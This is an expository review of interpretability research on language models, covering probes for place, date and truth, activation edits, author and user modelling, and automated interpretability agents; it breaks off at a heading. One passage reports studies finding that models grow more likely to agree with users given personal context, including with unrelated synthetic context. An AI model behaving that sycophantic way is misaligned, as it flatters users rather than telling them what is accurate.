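The probe was a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Stack the activations into a matrix $A$ with one row per name, and the true coordinates or dates into $Y$. Training finds the weights

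$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2 ,$$

and the prediction for a new name is its activation times $\hat W$. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for on names outside its training set. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The scores below come from a layer about 60% of the way through each model.

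| Dataset | Names | Linear, 7B model | Linear, 70B model | Nonlinear, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

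The larger model did better on every dataset. Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which suggests that the early layers assemble the information from the tokens of the name. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

The last column shows their test of linearity, which used a small neural network with 256 hidden units that could also detect locations encoded nonlinearly. It scored at most about 0.02 higher than the linear probe on any dataset or model, and it scored lower on New York. The network found little geographic information beyond what the linear probe found, though it may have missed some.

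Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the place name made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve the location whether or not it is asked to. The researchers were surprised that putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy. Writing names in capitals reduced it less. For headlines, reading the activation at a full stop added to the end worked better than at the last word.

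### Who drew the map?

A probe could still score highly on a model that has no map, only a yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could learn to add 46 degrees of latitude when the France feature is on and 36 when the Japan feature is on. It would put Lille and Marseille in the same spot, but its world map would look quite good, even though all the geometry came from the labels used to train the probe.

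Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the training set. They measured the error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the 70B model, the average error for a country rose from 0.071 when the training set included some of its places to 0.164 when it included none. The error rose from 0.121 to 0.188 for US states, and from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance, for New York boroughs. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119).

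The probe lost a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar regions, but it usually placed them in the right direction relative to other places. The researchers call this "weak evidence" that the model had learned the features itself and that the probe had memorized how to convert them to human coordinates. They concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cut across national borders would give the same result.

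The probe transferred better between kinds of place. Leaving a whole category of world places out of the training data raised the 70B model's error only from 0.113 to 0.147, which is evidence against separate latitude directions for, say, cities and lakes. The exception was entertainment, where leaving out a category such as books raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271, although the probe still put the works in roughly the right order.

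*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much of this a much simpler system could do. It ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name predicted the coordinates of world places with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, and years of death with 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2 did clearly better, but Barenholtz found that its advantage lay mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every representation ordered the items poorly. These findings fit the country-feature explanation well.

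Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes scoring a probe by how much of the available room for improvement it uses:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}} .$$

The floor is what simple inputs predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. Garg uses the spelling of the names as the floor and attributes half to two-thirds of the raw scores for world and US places to spelling, but the probes still recover 63–77% of what remains. The language model is therefore doing something substantial with place names, though less than the raw $R^2$ of 0.9 suggests.

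### Neurons for place and date

None of these results shows that the model uses the locations it encodes. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore searched the feed-forward layers, where each neuron reads from one direction in the activation and writes along another. They looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some that tracked the location or date of every type of item in their data. These neurons got their weights only from training to predict the next token, without coordinate or date labels, so the probe can't have created the pattern.

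Neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19", held the neuron at a series of fixed values, and measured the probabilities for the next digit. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. They also compared it with nine other neurons from the same layer.

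They also set single neurons to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles. Zeroing one space neuron worsened predictions most where the next word was "Europe", as after "the highest mountain in". Zeroing another most affected predictions of codes for types of climate. The results for time are harder to interpret, because zeroing neuron 3610 did the most harm to predictions of song and album titles, which depend on much more than a date.

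Three prompts provide very little evidence. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, ran a much larger test on the same 7B model, with 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. Modell fitted a curve through activation space, rather than one straight direction, with a point for each year. He then added the vector for a target year to the activation at the end of a work's title, which made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the target. The intervention worked best at layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards, though the dates were still about as easy to read from the activations there. The late interventions presumably failed because later positions in the text had already picked up the date.

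Modell's results support the claim that the model uses dates but complicate the claim about directions. For US places, the activations encoded some other feature more precisely than latitude or longitude. Many of the learned features corresponded to individual states.

### True and false statements

Truth is harder to probe than location because many other properties correlate with it. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but critics showed that some of those probes failed on sentences containing "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suspected that such probes had learned one of these correlated properties instead of truth.

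They wrote sets of simple statements, each with a fixed template. The statements in one set place a city in a country, and those in another give an English meaning for a Spanish word. Two more sets contain statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. They negated the city and Spanish statements with "not", and joined city statements with "and" or "or". They also used messier collections from other researchers, including claims about companies. By "true" they mean only that a statement is factually correct, regardless of whether it is sincere or follows instructions.

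Negation also separates truth from probability. In Llama-2-70B, the truth of the Spanish statements had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the model gave them. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.89, because a model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". As a further control, the researchers built 10,000 texts that make no factual claim and end in either a likely or an unlikely token.

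To find out where the model might store truth, the researchers ran it on two versions of a prompt that asks for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, one stating that Toronto is in Canada and the other that Chicago is. They then copied activations from the true version into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how much the verdict shifted. Three places mattered: the name of the city, the last word and full stop of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The researchers took their activations from the end of the statement.

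They analyzed these activations with principal component analysis, which uses no true or false labels and finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the 13B and 70B models, the top two directions separated the true statements in each set from the false ones. The sets were designed so that little besides truth would vary, which made separation easier, but the first direction from the city statements also separated true from false statements in several of the messier collections.

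True and false statements didn't always separate along the same direction in different datasets. In the 7B model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, one direction separated true from false for both. Marks and Tegmark think larger models represent more abstract properties. A smaller model might represent something like whether two things go together, which would make "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" both look true.

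### The difference-of-means probe

To get a direction from labelled statements, the usual method is logistic regression, the standard yes-or-no probe. Marks and Tegmark used something simpler. They averaged the activations of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and subtracted:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is an activation measured from the overall mean. They call this a mass-mean probe.

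A two-dimensional example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose a true statement contributes $(2,0)$ to the activation and a false one $(-2,0)$, while a statement about Asia adds $(1,1)$ and one about Europe adds $(-1,-1)$. The true statements are then at $(3,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with mean $(2,0)$, and the false ones are at $(-1,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$, with mean $(-2,0)$. The difference of means is $(4,0)$, which is exactly the direction in which truth changes the activation. Logistic regression, trained for long enough, converges to the direction $(1,-1)$, which gives the widest gap between the two groups because it cancels the contribution of the continent. Both directions classify all four points correctly.

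The two probe directions can have different effects when used to edit activations. If each shift is scaled so that its own probe gives the shifted average false statement the same score as the average true one, the shifts are $(4,0)$ and $(2,-2)$. Suppose later layers use only the first number to classify statements as true or false. Adding $(4,0)$ moves the false statements to $(3,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and both now count as true. Adding $(2,-2)$ moves them to $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-3)$, and the second still counts as false. If later layers used the direction $(1,-1)$ instead, both shifts would work.

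Leaning away from the continent's direction helps when classifying new statements from the training distribution. Marks and Tegmark therefore use $\sigma(\theta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}x)$ for these statements, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. This adjusts the boundary between true and false but keeps $\theta$ as the estimate of the truth direction.

### From one kind of fact to another

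A probe that detects truth itself should work on subjects it wasn't trained on. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations, regardless of training method. This is the paper's most striking transfer result, because the two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except that they can be true or false.

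Training probes on statements together with their opposites usually made them more accurate. Adding negated city statements improved accuracy mainly on other negated statements, while adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved accuracy on datasets that resembled neither. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did well where probability correlates with truth, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative, so probability alone can't explain why the truth probes transfer between datasets.

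The researchers then tried to change the model's verdicts. They gave it two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, and added or subtracted a probe's direction at the end of that statement. Let $d$ be the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE. The effect of making false statements look true is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{false, edited}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}} .$$

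An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. If $d$ were −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, an effect of 0.85 would raise $d$ for the false ones to +0.56.

| Training set | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
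| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Editing the 13B model with a direction learned from sentences about cities could largely reverse its true/false labels for statements about Spanish vocabulary. In that model, difference of means worked much better than logistic regression for this editing, even though the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the gap was smaller, and logistic regression sometimes worked better.

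In the bottom row, a direction that only separates likely from unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 on the 13B model, and the researchers don't fully know why. They point out that probability and truth nearly coincide in the Spanish statements. Repeating the edits on the negated statements, where probability and truth diverge, would have been a better test. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that the simple statements can't be used to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

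The truth study has the better causal evidence by the standards both papers set, though neither paper makes this comparison. Gurnee and Tegmark say that a good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information, and their interventions changed single neurons that resembled the probe's direction. Marks and Tegmark changed activations along the probe's direction itself, on a different subject from the one the probe was trained on, and measured the effect over a whole set of statements.

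### What they claimed about world models

In a thread reproduced in New Savanna's *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023), Gurnee announced the space and time paper by saying that he and Tegmark had found "a literal map of the world" inside Llama-2. In one version of their abstract, they report "preliminary evidence" that language models learn a world model. The psychologist Gary Marcus quoted a stronger line from the paper, that models learn "literal world models". He had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, replying in *muddles about models* that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models".

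In the ICLR 2024 version of the paper, Gurnee and Tegmark are more careful. They write that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", and that a map of places and dates isn't itself a dynamic causal model. They "conjecture, but do not show" that these ingredients support a fuller causal model that the network uses for inference. They also don't think the models use latitude and longitude as their own coordinates. They guess that the models have a mesh of reference points at several scales and represent each place as a blend of its nearest points. Modell's state-sized features look rather like such a mesh.

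Marks and Tegmark conclude that, at sufficient scale, language models linearly represent whether a factual statement is true. They tested only Llama-2. Later work has found circular features and a second truth dimension, so a single direction may not be enough even for truth.

### Newer models

Researchers have repeated parts of this work on newer models, with some important differences. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the coordinate probe to language models tuned for finding locations. Its probe is nonlinear, so it measures how much geographic information a layer contains rather than whether that information lies along a direction. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2 and Qwen3-4B for quantities such as a table's column number, which the probes identified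 at least 98% of the time. The probes could also partly read the size of a number, with an $R^2$ between 0.54 and 0.69, but Bassi and Tomar found no orderly line or curve in how the models represent it. Their interventions tested only whether a probe could still read the quantity, not whether the models' output changed.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that simple probes can identify a truth direction when a model represents one distinctly, and that these probes generalize well. Ravfogel, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggests that such directions might form because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes generalize much less well when checking a statement takes even a few steps. The statements that Marks and Tegmark used, like "The city of Denver is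 in Vietnam", take hardly any steps to check.

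## Language models as models of speakers and situations

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicts text better if it infers what the writer believes, wants and intends, because a statement's truth is often a poor guide to whether a text will contain it. Someone who believes the earth is flat will write other false things too, so a model that assigned high probability only to true statements would predict that person's web page badly.

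He gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first and added that this is wrong.

### From an author's mind to the next word

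Andreas describes authors using the belief-desire-intention model, a standard framework for goal-directed behaviour. An author has beliefs $B$ about the state of the world and desires $D$ about how it should be. From these the author forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and then produces an utterance $U$:

$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I\sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot\mid B,D), \qquad U\sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot\mid I).$$

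A training corpus contains only $U$. But an author's beliefs influence the whole document, so its beginning helps predict its end. Suppose an author begins presenting the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else such an author would believe, even if almost nobody in the training data thinks rutabagas are sentient.

The ideal prediction is an average over possible authors. If $a$ stands for an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, then

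$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_a p(x_{t+1}\mid a, x_{1:t})\;p(a\mid x_{1:t}).$$

The last factor is an inference about the author. A perfect predictor must output the same probabilities as this formula, but that doesn't prove that anything inside the predictor corresponds to $a$. Andreas therefore makes two testable claims. The first is that current models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people it mentions. The second is that these representations cause the model's predictions, much as an author's state of mind causes the writing.

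Neither claim implies that the model itself is an agent. The people who wrote the texts in a large corpus contradict one another, so Andreas sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything, and he attributes beliefs only to the particular author the model is simulating. He also admits that the scheme is a simplification, because people write some texts with no particular intention, and automated processes produce others.

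### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

To illustrate the argument, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions drawn at random from its author's beliefs, without identifying the author. He trained an LSTM on 10,000 of these articles. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

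Some arithmetic shows why it pays to infer the author. Suppose the A and B sets are the same size and don't overlap. An O-type author then draws from the A set half the time, so after $k$ propositions that all come from the A set, the probability that the author is A-type is

$$\frac{1}{1+2^{-k}}.$$

After five propositions, this probability is 0.97, and the probability that the next one comes from the A set is about 0.985. A model that ignored the author would put the latter at 0.5.

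A linear probe on the network's activation at the fifth token identified the author type of 98% of new articles. If each proposition is one token, no method could do much better, because one in 16 O-type articles opens with five propositions from the same side. When Andreas started the network from the average activation for A-type articles, 89% of the articles it generated were A-type. Without that starting activation, 31% of the articles it generated were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author.

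The experiment shows that a network can learn to represent authors without labels, but it tested this only in a world designed to make it easy. The authors in that world have beliefs but no goals, and Andreas concedes that real people don't write by listing random facts.

### Reviews and trick questions

For evidence from realistic text, Andreas turned to other researchers' experiments. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 neurons predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas counts sentiment as part of what a reviewer intends to communicate, but it is also a property of the words themselves, so this is a rather easy case.

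His evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, which consists of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard prompt, GPT-3 answered about 38% truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any facts about the questions. One would expect these results if the model simulates authors with different goals, but the experiment measured only outputs, so it can't show that the model represents those goals internally.

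Andreas gives several reasons why models still fail. Inferring hidden variables correctly is hard without labels, so he suggests annotating a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals. A person's full state of mind also wouldn't fit into the few thousand tokens that models could read at once in 2022. Transformers do a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas planning algorithms search through many branches for as long as they need. He describes the representations found so far as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks". All the evidence comes from English.

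### The argument that form isn't enough

Two years earlier, Bender and Koller (2020) had argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set $M$ of pairs $(e,i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is an intent it can convey. The intent concerns something outside language, and understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. A corpus contains only the expressions, so they argue that more text wouldn't help.

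Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It gets so good at spotting patterns in their messages that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" to any object, so it can only send a vague compliment. When she later asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful advice. Its earlier replies made sense only because she supplied the meaning herself.

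In a second example, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any sample inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They agree that the test is unfair, but argue that this is because the training data leaves out what the model would need to learn.

Andreas agrees that a language model as a whole has no communicative intent, and he opens his paper with a self-contradictory GPT-3 sample about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese until their mother died but whose mother always used to make it for them. But he argues that a model can learn about authors' minds without direct evidence of them. Models learn grammatical structure that nobody has labelled because it helps them predict text, and he expects them to learn about authors' intentions for the same reason.

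The two sides use different standards. Andreas asks whether a model has an internal state that plays the same role in generating text as an intention does in a person, while Bender and Koller ask whether words connect to anything outside the text. The encyclopedia experiment would have worked equally well with meaningless symbols in place of propositions, so Bender and Koller could accept its result without changing their position. They already grant that models learn some "reflection" of meaning.

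*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) continues the dispute with a probabilistic model of a speaker and a listener. The speaker's meaning depends on the context, and the listener infers it from both the utterance and the context they share. Andreas's scheme does not include this shared context, which written corpora often omit.

### Beakers, chests and keys

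In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) responded empirically to Bender and Koller. They looked for facts that a text implies but doesn't state. For example, if a chest contains only a key and you pick up the key, the chest is now empty.

The researchers used text from two domains, Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of a row of beakers, then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing the coloured liquids. TextWorld generates simple text adventures in which a player explores rooms and handles objects, and many facts are unknown until the player discovers them. The researchers fine-tuned BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million) on each domain. Unlike Llama-2, these models have an encoder in which each position can draw on later text as well as earlier text. The model's representation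 of the words that introduce a beaker can therefore include information about what happens to it afterwards.

For Alchemy, the probe averages the activations over the opening description of beaker $b$ to get $h_b$. It then compares $h_b$ with the model's own encoding $e_{v,c}$ of each sentence saying that the beaker has amount $v$ of colour $c$:

$$(\hat v,\hat c)=\arg\max_{v,c}\; e_{v,c}\cdot(Wh_b+\beta).$$

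Training adjusts only $W$ and $\beta$. The TextWorld probe is similar but labels each proposition true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of entities and of complete situations for which the probe got every fact right.

| What the prediction is based on | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
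| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Most of the advantage comes from pretraining on general text, which is good evidence that the models didn't just learn the quirks of the two domains. The Alchemy result is weaker than it looks, because an accuracy of 75% is only about 13 points better than assuming that every beaker still holds what it started with. With BART, the probe was wrong for 45% of the beakers whose contents had changed and 13% of the others.

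The linear probe may be partly responsible for the low accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final situation from the same activations, it got 53.5% of Alchemy situations completely right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. The activations may therefore encode much of the situation nonlinearly, although a decoder that powerful could also be computing some of it itself.

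The researchers then tested whether the models use this information. They wrote two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. They then replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. A model that uses these representations should now treat both beakers as empty. The share of T5's next instructions that fitted this situation rose from 37.9% to 75.4%, and BART's rose from 20.4% to 57.7%.

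This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the edit changed the text in the way the researchers had predicted. Andreas overstated the result a year later when he wrote that the models "never" gave instructions to pour out a beaker edited to be empty. In the original results, 15.5% of T5's instructions and 35.2% of BART's were inconsistent with the second beaker being empty. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated a model's predictions on Alchemy instead of probing its activations, and got results contrary to those of Li and colleagues. Adding the true state of the beakers to the training text improved the model, so it evidently hadn't learned to track that state fully from the instructions alone.

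Li and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are far simpler than the one with the coconut catapult. Bender and Koller could also reply that the researchers, not the model, connected the activations to beakers. But the models tracked changes that the text left unstated, which goes beyond recording which words tend to occur together. Researchers dispute the criteria for deciding whether that amounts to a world model.

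### Programs for a robot

A computer program has an exact meaning, which makes it easier to say what a model has learned. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on programs for Karel, a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Karel can move forward, turn left, turn right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each of the 500,000 training examples contains five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a random program of 6 to 10 operations that turns each starting grid into its final one. The examples don't include the intermediate grids that the program produces.

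The researchers then gave the model new pairs of grids and had it write a program for each pair. For the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs were correct, and at one point it answered every problem with nine instructions to pick up a marker. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but only 25% were correct. In the last quarter, accuracy climbed to 92.4%.

As the model wrote, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for the direction the robot faced, the robot's position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They scored the probes by the geometric mean of the three accuracies. During the second half of training, this score and the share of correct programs rose closely together ($R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the probe).

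That still leaves open whether the language model or the probe works out the intermediate states. The activations might hold only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far, and the probe, which was trained on the intermediate states, might have learned to run the program. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the operations. They kept the same programs and activations, recalculated where the robot would end up under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations contain only a list of operations, probes should learn the new meanings about as easily as the real ones.

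One new language, "flip", swaps left and right. The "adversarial" language changes the meaning of every operation, so "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. At the end of training, the probes scored as follows for the robot's current state.

| Probe | Real meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
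| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The real meanings score higher in every comparison, so the model seems to have learned something about what the operations do. The larger drop for the adversarial language is harder to interpret than Jin and Rinard suggest. Four of its five operations turn the robot, compared with two in the real language, so the robot's direction may be harder to track. Flip avoids that problem, and its gap, though small, widened as the model got better at writing programs. A small gap is also expected if the activations encode the real state, because away from obstacles a probe can get the flipped path by reflecting the real one. Even so, the probe scored 80.6% for meanings the model never learned, so the 82.3% for the real meanings would have proved little without the control.

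Memorization can't explain the result either. Every training program had at least six operations, so the model had never seen the state a program reaches after one to five operations. The strongest probe still read the robot's direction correctly 87 to 89% of the time at those early steps.

Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model encodes what it is about to write, but the evidence is thin. Their strongest probe scored 77.3% when predicting the robot's state two operations ahead, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the state stays the same. One operation ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% for the same assumption.

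Their control, which they call an intervention, changes the labels given to the probe, not the model's activations. It therefore shows more clearly than the beaker experiment what the model represents, but it does not show whether the model uses that representation to write its programs.

The result weakens one of Bender and Koller's replies to their critics. They conceded that Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner could use these tests to learn meaning. But they thought the learner's developers would first have to build in the ability to recognize and interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard used an off-the-shelf transformer with no such ability built in. The result does not affect the original Java example, because that example excludes sample inputs and outputs.

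### Characters, users and assistants

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, including Rott Shaham (2025), traces how a model answers questions about what characters in a story believe. The researchers wrote stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without the other noticing. To answer a question, the model first retrieves an identifier for the relevant state, then uses it to retrieve the word for that state. If one character can see the other, a further step retrieves what the observed character did and updates the observer's beliefs. Probing alone can show that beliefs are readable from a model's internal states, but this study also describes how the model uses them to answer.

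A chatbot's user is also an author, and information about the user's beliefs and goals would help to predict the text. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes that identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. But Garg got about the same accuracy from the wording of the conversations alone, using counts of short strings of letters and words and no language model. The probes' accuracy may therefore reflect only users' word choices. Garg points out that this doesn't rule out a representation of the user in the model. Testing for one would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal these attributes.

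*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) offers better evidence because it includes an intervention. Its method learns a compact representation of the user that researchers can read and write back into the model. Changing the intent that the model attributed to the user changed whether it refused the same request. This is the kind of causal link that Andreas had claimed.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025), from MIT, tested how two weeks of real context from each of 38 people affected models' outputs. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately from that context, as one would expect if they model the speaker. They also became more likely to agree with the user in general, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stored user profile. Some models did so even when given synthetic context unrelated to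 the user, so not all of this sycophancy comes from modelling a particular person.

The assistant may be one more simulated author. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted activation directions for 275 personas and found that they vary along only a few main dimensions, one of which relates to the default helpful assistant. Training ties models only loosely to that character, and they can drift away from it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the activations of Gemma-3-4B-IT when it answered as itself, played an assigned persona or wrote a story about a character. Some features were specific to one persona, while others separated the detached assistant from a model immersed in a role. The assistant could also reappear while the model was playing a persona. This fits Andreas's picture, in which a model simulates many speakers, better than the idea that training replaces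 them all with one.

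## Letting AI systems write the explanations

In almost every experiment described so far, a person first decided what to look for. Researchers had to think of beakers, or of years of death, before they could train a probe to find them. Large models have too many parts for people to study them all this way. The feed-forward layers of Llama-2-7B contain about 350,000 neurons, and a researcher who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly 30 years of full-time work.

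CSAIL's multimodal interpretability team thinks AI systems should do this work instead, partly to save labour. In MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Schwettmann suggests that agents able to form and test their own hypotheses may detect behaviours that scientists would otherwise struggle to find. She also thinks such agents could offer a general way to explain other systems, whereas most existing methods suit one kind of model or question. The team hopes that nearly autonomous agents will eventually audit other systems under human supervision. Andreas, who has worked on the team's main projects, also pursues a more radical version of the idea, in which the model under study learns to explain itself.

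### Captions for neurons

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues presented MILAN, the team's early system for captioning neurons in vision models. It starts from the images that activate a neuron most strongly and describes what they have in common. According to MIT CSAIL, MILAN writes open-ended descriptions in ordinary language, while some older methods picked labels from a fixed vocabulary.

Such a caption can be plausible and still wrong. If the images that most activate a neuron all show men in dinner jackets, the caption "formal clothes" fits them, but the neuron may respond only to the bow tie, or to the chin above it. Looking harder at the same images won't show which. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) describe the automated methods of the time as useful almost exclusively for generating hypotheses.

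### Functions with known answers

To improve on captions, the team needed to tell good explanations from bad ones, but nobody knows the correct description of a neuron in a trained network. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a collection of more than 2,000 functions with known correct descriptions. An explainer can run a function on any input and see the output, but it can't see the code.

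A thousand of the functions do arithmetic, and another thousand manipulate strings, for example by reversing a word and then replacing a letter. The rest imitate parts of a language model. For these, the researchers instructed an open model, Vicuna-13B, to behave like a neuron that responds to one concept, such as plants, or like a module that recalls one kind of fact. Some of the functions have exceptions that are easy to miss. One gives the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined", so an explainer that tries only Japan and France will miss the exception.

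For a numeric function $f$, the explainer writes its own version $g$, which passes if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

for inputs between −128 and 128. This test alone can miss important errors. Suppose $f(x)=|x|$ except between 90 and 110, where it always returns 64. An explainer that answers $|x|$ and overlooks the exception has an error of about 0.02, well within the limit. FIND also asks for the endpoints of any such interval, which would catch the mistake. To score descriptions in words, a language model reads the description and three input-output pairs, and has to pick the one pair that came from the function. Pure guessing would succeed a third of the time.

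The team's best agent did better than methods that couldn't choose their own inputs, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Rott Shaham told MIT CSAIL that the agents were good at describing a function's overall behaviour but often overlooked details, especially where the function was noisy or irregular. She thought they probably hadn't tried enough inputs there. Giving the agents relevant examples at the start made their descriptions much more accurate.

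### One run of MAIA

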